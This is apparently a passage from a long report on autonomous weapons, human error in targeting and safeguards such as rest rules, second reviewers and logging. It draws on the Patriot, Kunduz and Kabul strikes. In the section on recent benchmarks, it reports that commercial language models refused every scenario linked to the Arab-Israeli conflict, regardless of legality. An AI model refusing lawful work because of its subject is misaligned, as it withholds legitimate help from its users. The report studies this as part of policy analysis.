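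The argument holds only if commanders will risk the robot and waiting endangers nobody else. For a robot guarding a sleeping platoon, the threshold falls back to 50 per cent, because an attacker who gets past it will kill soldiers. The same calculation applies to a robot that a person steers by video, since the operator is in no danger either. The ability to wait therefore comes from sending a machine into danger, and doesn't require letting it choose its targets.

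The case for autonomy has to rest on Arkin's other reasons, which depend on technology that he admits is unfinished. The unsolved problems he lists include recognising people who are hors de combat, and he expects machines to outperform soldiers, but "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium on deployment until the weapons met international standards, and would then use them only in narrow situations, alongside soldiers. In a chapter published by UNODA (2017), he wrote that software with ethical rules was probably a decade or two away from use in battle.

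### The human whom critics imagine

Critics of autonomous weapons say that a machine lacks the understanding and compassion needed to apply the law. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller, a professor of international law, argues that these critics are comparing the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls his anger and does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. Meanwhile, sensors and AI are improving quickly. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than people do.

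He is right about the comparison, but the conclusion also requires that machines will make fewer errors than humans in the same conditions, which evidence of human weakness cannot establish. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Trabucco and Heller add in *Beyond the Ban* that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. Both figures are shares of losses, so they do not show how often soldiers made mistakes. Only eight vehicles were lost in other ways, so friendly fire would account for most of the losses even if gunners seldom made a mistake.

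Heller also denies that autonomous weapons decide anything because, he argues, they carry out targeting rules that people wrote, so a person has still decided to kill, only earlier. He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from M. L. Cummings. People would select a lawful target in advance and make sure that the weapon could complete that particular mission, working away from battle and with time to think.

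This is a form of advance planning, and it works well for a fuel store in a disused quarry. On the road near the town, the captain could plan calmly in the afternoon but still not know where the excavator would be at midnight. Whoever activates the weapon may also not be calm if they have just lost a platoon leader.

### The freedom not to kill

In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even on the assumption that such weapons follow the law at least as well as people do. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so a soldier can spare an enemy out of pity, on principle or on a whim. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever its programming allows, so an army that relied on such weapons might use all the force the law permits against every lawful target. Shany and Shereshevsky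 think this would damage the human dignity of both attackers, who could no longer choose to spare a target, and targets, who could no longer hope to be spared.

They borrow an example from Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but held fire, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". A weapon with a perfect target profile for enemy soldiers would have attacked him.

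Heller replies that compassion has little role in most modern killing. A bombardier at 25,000 feet cannot see the details that might move him to spare someone, and compassion does not prevent accidental deaths. Mercy may also lead to deaths later. In another of Walzer's cases, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy frightened off a German who was enjoying the spring weather, instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller argues that if enough soldiers behaved like this, their side would lose the war, which would be bad if it was resisting aggression.

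The sergeant's complaint shows that mercy can be a mistake, but not that soldiers should lose the power to show it. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine might reduce harm so dramatically that armies should use it despite the loss of this power. Trabucco and Heller go further, arguing that a ban in those circumstances would mean choosing more deaths over fewer simply because humans were doing the killing. Their argument is convincing if the machine would save many civilians. If it would save only a few, and would kill many soldiers whom people would have spared, whether armies should use it depends on how often people actually spare them.

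### Whether orders can include mercy

A commander can already order more mercy than the law requires. The captain could set the munition to ignore any vehicle driving away from the town, and it would spare every retreating carrier, including those that an angry sergeant would have destroyed. But the enemy could learn this rule, withdraw safely and attack again the next night. No one could have written a rule for Orwell's case, because no one would think to list a soldier holding up his trousers as a reason not to fire. A general instruction to spare anyone who looked pitiful would leave software to interpret what the commander meant, which is the danger Davidovic sees in language-model agents.

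Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon able to show restraint would weaken their argument. They see few signs that states plan to build one, and doubt that restraint programmed in advance would count as choice. But they also value a soldier's decision to spare someone out of "sheer whim". A weapon that spared one lawful target in twenty at random would give its targets as much hope as a capricious soldier would. If sparing people at random seems worthless, then Orwell's decision matters because he saw the man as someone like himself. In that case, their position is closer to the argument from compassion than they intend.

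It is unclear how often soldiers under stress show mercy. Heller cites a figure from the Vietnam War that about 90 per cent of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. This does not measure mercy, because soldiers who fired may still have spared someone, and those who did not may have been terrified or had no target. The famous stories of mercy come from quiet moments, such as at Anzio, where the soldiers had time to discuss what to do. In the police experiment with the plastic bullets, fear made officers more likely to shoot people who were surrendering. Mercy is probably rarest where stress is greatest, so an operator with a video feed and a few minutes to decide may be more likely to show it than an infantryman in a trench.

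### Emotion in the person who gives the order

Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, argues that emotion is part of moral judgement. In her view, empathy and caution help people notice what matters in a confusing situation and restrain themselves. She accepts that emotions also lead to revenge killings. But she thinks replacing people with AI is the wrong remedy, partly because AI is so opaque that its results are arguably no more predictable than human behaviour. She would use AI only to support human decisions.

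Wilson does not show that emotions under fire do more good than harm, and the survey of American troops in Iraq linked anger to the mistreatment of civilians, which is a reason for caution. But her argument does not require the decision-maker to be afraid, because an operator can care about the family on a farm trailer without fearing for his own life.

Commanders' emotions could also still affect the use of force after soldiers were removed from the battlefield. A commander enraged by an attack might widen the target profile or raise the number of civilian deaths that officers may risk. Some soldiers would hesitate over such orders, but the weapons would carry them out. Heller answers that soldiers seem far more likely to obey an unlawful order than to refuse it, and that designers could build in legal rules that no operator could override. He notes that Arkin's design requires permission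 from two people to change such rules. This would help if the second person did not answer to the enraged commander. Even then, the rules would protect only those whom the software recognised as civilians.

### The same mistake in every copy

Soldiers' mistakes vary, whereas every copy of a program has the same faults. Suppose 100 sergeants each see one excavator at night, and each has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for a troop carrier (the numbers are invented). On average they will destroy two excavators, and the chance that they destroy ten or more is far below one in a thousand. If instead 100 munitions run the same software, and its latest update has a 2 per cent chance of making it mistake every excavator for a carrier, the average is still two, but the munitions will probably destroy either none or all 100.

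A force that compared only averages would treat the two as equally safe. The munitions are more dangerous if they all fly on the same night, because nobody can learn from the first strike in time to prevent the rest. An enemy who discovers what fools one can also fool the others.

Once somebody finds a fault in shared software, engineers can correct every copy, whereas 100 sergeants would each need retraining. Human mistakes are not fully independent either. The crew of the Vincennes misled one another, and several Israeli units in Shejaiya took the hostages' calls for help as a trap. Still, a sergeant who had not heard the rumour might have looked again. An army can keep some of the protection that independent judgment gives by updating a few munitions first and having a person check their early target nominations before the rest fly.

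### Machines that delay, warn or block a strike

An army could also use software to prevent mistaken attacks while leaving the decision to kill with a person who is not under fire. Arkin's "ethical governor", a prototype he describes in the UNODA chapter, blocks any attack that would break prohibitions drawn from the law and the rules of engagement. It permits any other attack only if a human commander has ordered it. The same check could sit between an operator's trigger and a remotely controlled weapon.

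Whether the software should block a strike or only delay it depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose operators approve 1,000 strikes, of which 10 are mistakes. The software flags 8 of the 10, but also 5 per cent of the 990 correct ones, or about 50. If each flag causes a 15-second pause for a second look, the pauses add up to less than 15 minutes. If each flag cancels the strike, the force loses about 50 lawful attacks to prevent 8 wrongful ones, and some of its own soldiers may have needed those attacks to survive. Blocking is better kept for cases where the software is seldom wrong, such as a strike outside the permitted area. For the rest, a pause and a warning are enough, provided operators do not become careless because they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

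Heller would object that a remote operator is still a biased human. The Uruzgan strike supports him, since the drone crew played down the analysts' mention of children. Software could have held that strike until somebody outside the crew had dealt with the analysts' report.

Shany and Shereshevsky accept arrangements in which software only advises, because the operator can still formally refuse, even if he usually defers to the machine. This standard is too weak, because an analyst who spends 20 seconds on each name can formally spare someone but will hardly ever learn anything that might move him to do so.

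On the road near the town, the software could make the munition circle once more whenever a carrier stopped or its hatches opened, and block any strike beside the houses. A rested operator at battalion headquarters would make the remaining decisions. Like any form of approval, this fails if the enemy jams the link, and it is too slow for stopping incoming missiles.

### What a fair comparison would need

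In 2022, Trabucco and Heller wrote that no systematic comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons existed, and proposed a way to make one. For each legal rule, researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance requires. They would measure how well soldiers and machines perform each task now, estimate how much both could improve, and identify the situations in which one does better than the other. One of their examples is a group of women cutting grass with metal sickles where the enemy has attacked before. A soldier or machine deciding whether to attack has to recognise civilian clothes, notice that the women wear no fighters' emblem, and tell cutting grass from digging a trench and a sickle from a rifle.

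Such a trial should show soldiers and software the same scenes and count both wrongful shootings and missed attackers. Suppose 1,000 scenes contain 900 harmless people and 100 attackers. Soldiers wrongly shoot 36 of the harmless people and miss 5 attackers, while the software shoots 9 and misses 30. The software shoots a quarter as many harmless people but misses six times as many attackers, and soldiers with orders to wait longer might have done equally well. Researchers should therefore adjust the soldiers' orders and the software's settings until both miss the same number of attackers, then compare the harm to everyone else. They should also report the likely consequences of each missed attacker, since losing a robot is less serious than losing a soldier.

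The conditions have to be equally hard for the soldiers and the software, so a trial that uses exhausted soldiers should also obstruct the software's camera, for example with mud. The scenes should include surrender, wounds, deception and objects absent from the software's training data. The trial also needs a third group of rested remote operators with software that can warn them. Without this group, the trial could show that software performs better than a frightened soldier, but not that an army should let the software decide.

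Recent tests of language models do not settle the question. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asked 21 models 519 questions based on American military doctrine and found systematic failures. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures how often models choose civilian targets in simulated conflicts, which is closer to an actual decision. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 scenarios and found that all of them fell short of the law to some degree. Even advanced models sometimes misjudged proportionality when several military aims competed.

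These results concern models that work through questions and simulations, so they are more relevant to decision-support software than to a munition that must tell an excavator from a troop carrier at night. They rank models against one another, so a low score does not show that a tired captain would have done better. *WARBENCH* found that how often a model refused requests was unrelated to how well it followed the law, and that the commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. If software meant to block unlawful strikes refused because of the subject, it would block lawful ones too.

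A battalion could run its own small version of the trial, using 200 video clips from its sector. It could test sergeants after a normal night's sleep and after a night on duty, the munition's software, and rested operators working with the software's warnings. If the software proved better at recognising excavators but worse at recognising surrender, the battalion could let it hold back strikes on suspected excavators and have a rested person watch for raised hands.

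## Organising crews, training and review

If the battalion's trial shows that a rested person should watch for raised hands, the battalion has to find one, preferably someone who still expects the software to make mistakes. That takes duty rosters, drills and standing orders, which must be in place before the fighting starts. Mistaken identification is the obvious problem to tackle first. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, human operators made most of the misidentifications that led US forces to harm civilians in Afghanistan.

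### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard. Safeguard was a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and its software handled ambiguous cases badly.

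The Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode. They began to use it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to handle each step. After the war, the Army was very pleased with the system, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, which had little effect.

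In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a radar-homing missile and shot it down in self-defence. Commanders wanted a second check before any further launch, so they kept the system in automatic mode but ordered the batteries to leave their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire.

Days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the batteries should prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. With no missile there, the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18. The two shootings killed three people.

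The standby rule was sensible, but under it an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. An extra step protects people only if everyone involved knows what it does, so crews need to rehearse the exact words of their orders in each mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not destroyed the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

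Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's help afterwards, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in, and that it is unrealistic to expect otherwise. If the crew is badly trained, the system is fully automatic in practice, even when policy requires human control.

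Hawley had predicted the accidents, so he may be inclined to see them as proof of his theory. By his count they were two of only 11 engagements, an alarming share. But friendly aircraft passed Patriot batteries thousands of times without harm, so an operator could serve through the whole war without seeing the system make a mistake. Reminders to stay alert seem unlikely to overcome that much reassuring experience.

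After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but made the batteries much slower to fire, and a ballistic missile can land before a distant headquarters answers. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. Requiring a second radar to confirm the track might have exposed the false missile within seconds.

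The Army has since added checks on engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that training is not much longer than before, that soldiers change jobs before they become proficient, and that similar mistakes recur in tests whenever events depart from the script. He wants crews to practise difficult cases instead of rote drills. Friendly fire still brings down aircraft. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a recent case in which nobody died.

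### Displays that show doubt

A display could show operators when to be suspicious, but this would help only if they acted on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practised five times with feedback, and then judged ten partly hidden aircraft in seven or ten seconds each. After most of these judgements, an AI system or a human analyst recommended an answer, and participants could switch to it. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The experimenters described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

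Participants switched after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching. It was 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. These differences are small, and switching was often the right choice, but they suggest that a one-day introduction to AI could make operators more trusting without making them more careful.

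*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on the same task with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9 per cent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

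The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but they also did much better in the practice rounds and took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. None of the participants was exhausted or in danger. The experiment tested whether people follow bad advice, but not whether they notice a problem when the machine gives no warning, as someone with a veto often must.

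Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading because it seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected if every easier round with an AI adviser was counted (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and an adviser in four of the nine conditions).

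The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the comparison group switched about as often under either description. This is encouraging for displays that show doubt, but the cadets would presumably act on a misleading label too. The descriptions in this experiment were no guide to accuracy, because the experimenters made both kinds of adviser wrong equally often.

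A warning should therefore be based on tests in similar conditions. "In night trials, two of ten such nominations were excavators" would help the sergeant more than "92 per cent confidence". The sergeant can read it in a few seconds and see which nominations need the full 90 seconds. If every nomination carries a warning, operators will soon stop reading the warnings.

The captain cannot redesign the display, and once a battalion has the equipment, it may be too late for anyone else to change it. Hawley describes US weapons development as an "irreversible waterfall", in which operators try the system only when designers can no longer change much. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) similarly links late feedback from operators to confusing interfaces and accidents. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, recommends requiring certification before the government awards a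 contract, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service.

Upgrades also create risks. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns that interfaces can mislead even highly trained pilots, and recommends that designers keep them consistent and explain any inconsistencies to existing users. The captain's easiest remedy is to tape beside the screen a list of objects the software misidentifies, and correct it after each update.

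### Rest, relief and a second reviewer

Suppose the software produces 400 nominations during a long operation, 40 of them wrong (the numbers are invented). A rested reviewer catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and lets 8 through. A tired reviewer catches 60 per cent and lets 16 through. If a second tired reviewer checks everything the first approved and catches 60 per cent of the remaining mistakes, an average of 16 × 0.4 = 6.4 get through. Two tired reviewers then seem slightly better than one rested reviewer.

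This holds only if their errors are independent, meaning that the cases the first reviewer misses are no harder for the second to catch than any others. Suppose 10 of the 40 are half-hidden excavators that no tired reviewer recognises, and that tired reviewers catch 80 per cent of the other 30. The first reviewer still catches 24 of the 40, or 60 per cent, and lets 16 through. Those 16 are the 10 excavators and 6 easier cases. The second reviewer catches 80 per cent of the 6 and none of the excavators, so 11.2 get through on average. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and trusts it, the total stays near 16.

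The second check also takes time. At 90 seconds per nomination, the first reviewer needs 10 hours for the 400 nominations, and the second needs more than nine hours for those that remain, time that one of them could have spent sleeping. If they take turns instead, and both stay rested, 8 wrong nominations get through and no nomination is delayed by a second check. A unit with only two reviewers should therefore use the second to relieve the first.

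A unit with more people can reserve a second reviewer for the strikes where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those near houses. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first reviewer's answer, and use a different source where possible. Two people looking at the same blurred video tend to make the same mistake. A scout's photograph might show the digging arm.

A battalion could measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by planting nominations it knows are wrong in the queue, as airports do with images of weapons in the X-ray pictures their screeners check. The software would have to block any strike on a planted target. If one nomination in 20 is a plant, reviewers spend about 5 per cent of their time on plants, but they also see mistakes often enough to keep expecting them.

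Mackworth's volunteers began to miss signals after half an hour, so that is a reasonable first guess at how long one person should watch a quiet screen. Because the new operator does not know what happened earlier, the outgoing operator should stay for about three minutes and hand over a written note of doubtful objects, the limits in force and the state of the radio link. Otherwise the new operator may not hear about the scout's report of the excavator.

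Longer rest is harder to provide. US Air Force crews must normally have 12 hours off duty before they fly, but an infantry company under attack cannot let everyone rest at once. If the captain can relieve only one person, that person should be whoever approves strikes near civilians. A tired driver or radio operator can also make serious mistakes, but someone else usually has a chance to notice them before a weapon fires.

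### Kunduz: a rushed crew without its equipment

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. The crew meant to hit an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized. The US special forces who requested the strike had been fighting for nearly five days and nights.

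General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, presented the military's findings that November. The crew had taken off early in an emergency, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. Electronic equipment then failed, which cut off the aircraft's video and its electronic messages to headquarters. The crew believed that a missile had targeted them, so they moved farther away. This made their aiming system less accurate, and it directed them to an open field. They instead chose the nearest large building, the hospital, which roughly matched the description they had heard over the radio.

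The crew and headquarters had several chances to discover the mistake. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, its system pointed to the correct building, but the crew still went by the description. They had seen no hostile activity at the hospital. About a minute before firing, they gave its coordinates to headquarters, where staff had the list of protected sites but did not notice that the coordinates matched a site on it. MSF telephoned 12 minutes into the attack, but headquarters did not understand what was happening until the firing had stopped.

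The investigators named fatigue and the high tempo of operations as contributing factors. Rest might have helped, but a rested crew would also have lacked the list and the video. The more useful lesson is that approval should automatically become stricter when equipment fails. If a crew loses its list of protected sites, it should not fire until someone at headquarters has compared the coordinates with the list and read the result back.

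Such a check takes a minute or two, during which soldiers could die if the enemy is about to overrun them. Headquarters at Kunduz believed that the troops needed immediate protection, but the commander who requested the strike could not see the target. An exception for emergencies should therefore require someone to state the immediate danger and how the targeted building is causing it. A direct telephone line from a hospital to an officer who can order a ceasefire would not slow an attack.

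### Kabul: eight hours of looking for a bomber

The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 was not rushed in the same way. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. US personnel had received intelligence warnings of another attack, possibly with a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one by drone for about eight hours, saw the driver visit a building they suspected and load containers they thought held explosives, and then destroyed the car in a courtyard. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and the containers held water. The missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

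Eight hours of watching did not protect Ahmadi, because almost everything he did was consistent with being either a bomber or an aid worker. White Corollas, for example, are extremely common in Kabul. Suppose a bomber would load heavy containers nine days out of ten, and an aid worker in a city short of water would do so eight days out of ten. Seeing the containers then raises the odds that the man is a bomber by only an eighth. Anyone who treats each such observation as further confirmation will grow more certain without having learned much.

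Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed mistakes in carrying it out, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss. He recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias and a review of how crews check for civilians.

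One such procedure is a red team, a separate group whose job is to argue that the target is innocent. It could ask what the crew would have seen by now if the driver were an aid worker. At Kabul the answer was "much the same", so the crew should have looked for evidence that could distinguish an aid worker from a legitimate target, such as who owned the building the driver had visited. There was ample time for this. In the last two minutes, the red team would also have needed a direct line to whoever could cancel the strike. The drawback is mostly the extra staff required, although a team that objects to every target will soon lose its influence.

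### Training people to hold fire

Procedures do little for a soldier who meets someone in a doorway and has half a second to decide whether to shoot. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) tested whether exercises could help. In the study, 88 young adults played a video game in which they had to shoot armed people and spare unarmed ones. Those who found it hard to stop an action they had begun shot more civilians, but general restlessness did not predict such mistakes.

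Participants then trained for an hour on each of three days. One group practised withholding responses, and they shot fewer civilians when they played the game again. The other group practised finding objects in pictures, and their results did not change. According to Duke Today's *Brain Training May Help Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2015), the first group also hit more of the right targets, so they had not simply become reluctant to shoot. But they played on the last day of training, and nobody knew how long the benefit would last.

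Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023) had less encouraging results in a later experiment, *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, whose analysis they registered in advance. They recruited 73 students for six half-hour training sessions, but only 49 finished enough of the training to be included. One group looked for weapons in pictures while ignoring a distracting item, and the other did the same task without the distraction. The first group improved on a simple test with arrows, but not on a computer test of whether to shoot. Because both groups practised looking for weapons, comparing them would not reveal any benefit from that practice. Even so, the result is a reason not to buy a computer exercise based on the first experiment.

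More realistic practice looks promising, though the evidence is uneven. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, found improvements among police officers who used their own weapons and live ammunition. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 7 of 24 participants fired at an unarmed person before a course with role-players and non-lethal ammunition, and none did afterwards. All 24 still fired at the armed attacker. Seven changes, all in the same direction, would occur by chance about once in 64 times. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, and participants may have learned to expect an unarmed person in the test.

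*Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training* compared two courses for police cadets, using live ammunition. Cadets on the traditional course got better at hitting a fixed shape quickly. Cadets taught where to look did not improve at this, but they made better decisions in video scenarios. An army that tests only speed and accuracy on a range would therefore choose the course that led to worse decisions.

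None of these experiments tested exhausted soldiers in real danger. A platoon with three hours for training would do better to spend them on scenarios in which people carry tools, surrender or stumble towards the soldiers than on a computer game. This training does not slow soldiers down in combat unless they learn to hesitate when someone is about to shoot, so the scenarios should also include people who attack.

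### Ethics training in Iraq

Holding fire also depends on what soldiers think they owe to civilians. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed a programme for a US infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers, seven to eight months into a 15-month deployment in Iraq. The soldiers' leaders showed them scenes from films and discussed with them how to treat non-combatants. The session lasted only 60 to 90 minutes, according to MDedge, a medical news site.

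The researchers anonymously surveyed 397 randomly chosen soldiers before the training and 421 others about three months after it. The share who admitted needlessly damaging private property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

These are large changes for such a short session, but the training may not have caused all of them. Soldiers who had just learned the approved answers may have been less willing to admit misconduct. There was no untrained brigade for comparison, and if the fighting eased between the two surveys, that alone could have reduced abuse. Even after the training, about four soldiers in ten were unwilling to report a comrade. The programme takes so little time that commanders should use it anyway, but not as a substitute for supervision.

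### Stricter approval after losses, and a right to refuse

Warner and colleagues also found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted unethical behaviour better than anything else they measured. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once they took combat into account. Commanders should therefore decide when to supervise a unit more closely by what it has recently been through, which they know at once, rather than wait for a diagnosis. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics* adds poor discipline and low levels of training as warning signs.

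A battalion might require an officer outside the platoon to approve any strike near homes during the 24 hours after the platoon loses someone, or once the person approving strikes has been on duty for 12 hours. Both time limits are judgements, and no experiment has established them. In the earlier example, each call to battalion took six minutes, long enough for a troop carrier moving at 30 kilometres an hour to travel three kilometres. The battalion can reduce this delay by keeping a rested officer on an open line while the rule applies. Troops in immediate danger could still defend themselves within the law without calling first.

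The order should apply automatically to everyone after a death, so that nobody is singled out. If a captain has to decide that a grieving sergeant is unfit, the sergeant may take it as an insult and the captain may put off the decision.

Soldiers must already refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but a right to pause an attack when in doubt is more useful in daily operations. Anyone who can see the target or hear the orders, including the most junior analyst, could say "hold" and briefly give a reason. The attack would resume only after the person in charge had answered. On aircraft carriers, even a junior sailor can stop a landing by reporting that the deck is not clear, and Hawley names carrier decks among the organisations that stay unusually reliable in dangerous work.

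A hold might delay firing by 15 seconds, which matters little when a drone is circling above a parked car but a great deal when a ship is under missile attack. Crews that face incoming missiles should therefore raise their doubts when they choose the system's settings. Elsewhere, commanders must not punish people for an honest but mistaken hold, or people will soon stop calling holds. Training has to include orders that warrant a hold, because a soldier who has only ever practised obeying is unlikely to speak up for the first time under fire. Few of the exhausted Norwegian cadets who held their fire tried to warn their comrades.

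### Records and investigation

Every system that helps to select targets should record what happened, as the Vincennes did. The log should include the video, the nominations and warnings on the screen, the software version, the orders and the times, as well as how long each person had been on duty and any doubts anyone raised. Automatic recording causes almost no delay, but typing takes time, so operators should dictate their reasons and complete the log afterwards.

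Investigators who know that an attack went wrong tend to see warning signs everywhere. To correct for this, they can show the recording to several fresh crews, mixed with recordings of lawful attacks, stopping each recording before the launch to ask whether the crew would fire. If most crews would also have fired, punishing one officer will not prevent the next mistake, but if most would have held fire, investigators have more reason to question the original crew's decision.

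Armed forces should examine near misses in the same way. The Army had 12 years' notice of the Patriot's problems from reports of near misses in 1991, in which no one died. Soldiers will describe their own near misses more freely if those accounts cannot be used to discipline them, so the safety inquiry should be separate from any criminal one. The safety inquiry must not be used to hide evidence of a crime, and prosecutors still need access to the recordings.

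An army is also poorly placed to judge itself. After the Kunduz strike, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry but did not get one. After the Kabul strike, officials first claimed that a second explosion proved the car held explosives, and General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike, following an investigation by The New York Times. Military records that the newspaper later obtained showed that analysts had suspected within minutes that civilians had been killed.

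The confirmation bias that led to the strike apparently also affected the first account of it. At least one reviewer should therefore come from outside the chain of command and have the authority to question survivors and see the original video. The review can take months, but an interim warning can be issued sooner. If a munition misclassifies an excavator as a troop carrier, every unit using the same software should be told before its next launch.

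### A checklist for an attack

This list suits attacks on ground targets. A missile-defence crew must complete the first part before switching the system on. An emergency may shorten a check, but it never removes the legal duty to do what is feasible to verify the target.

| When | Confirm that | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The person who approves the attack is rested and within duty hours | Relieve them, or pass the decision to someone rested |
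| Before | The unit has had no deaths or very heavy fighting in the past 24 hours | Get approval from outside the unit |
| Before | Someone has compared the coordinates with the current list of protected sites and read back the result | Do not attack |
| Before | The approver knows what the software confuses with the target, and whether any such object is near | Identify the target by other means, or do not launch |
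| Before | A second person has judged any strike near homes without seeing the first answer | Wait, unless delay puts troops in immediate danger |
| Before | Everyone knows what each order will do in the weapon's present mode | Explain the order and have the crew repeat it |
| During | The video, radio link and list of protected sites still work | Tighten approval; a weapon that has lost its link abandons its search |
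| During | The person at the screen has been watching for less than 30 minutes | Change over, with a written note |
| During | All the evidence still fits, including the coordinates | Hold until someone explains the mismatch |
| During | Someone has just looked for civilians, wounded people and signs of surrender | Look again, or break off |
| During | The person in charge has answered every call to hold | Do not resume |
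| After | Someone is looking for the wounded and for civilian victims | Send help, or ask others who can reach them |
| After | The unit has saved the video, messages, software version and duty hours | Secure them before the next mission |
| After | A reviewer from outside the chain of command has the original records | Do not announce that the strike was lawful |
| After | Every unit with the same software knows about any new fault | Suspend that use of the weapon |
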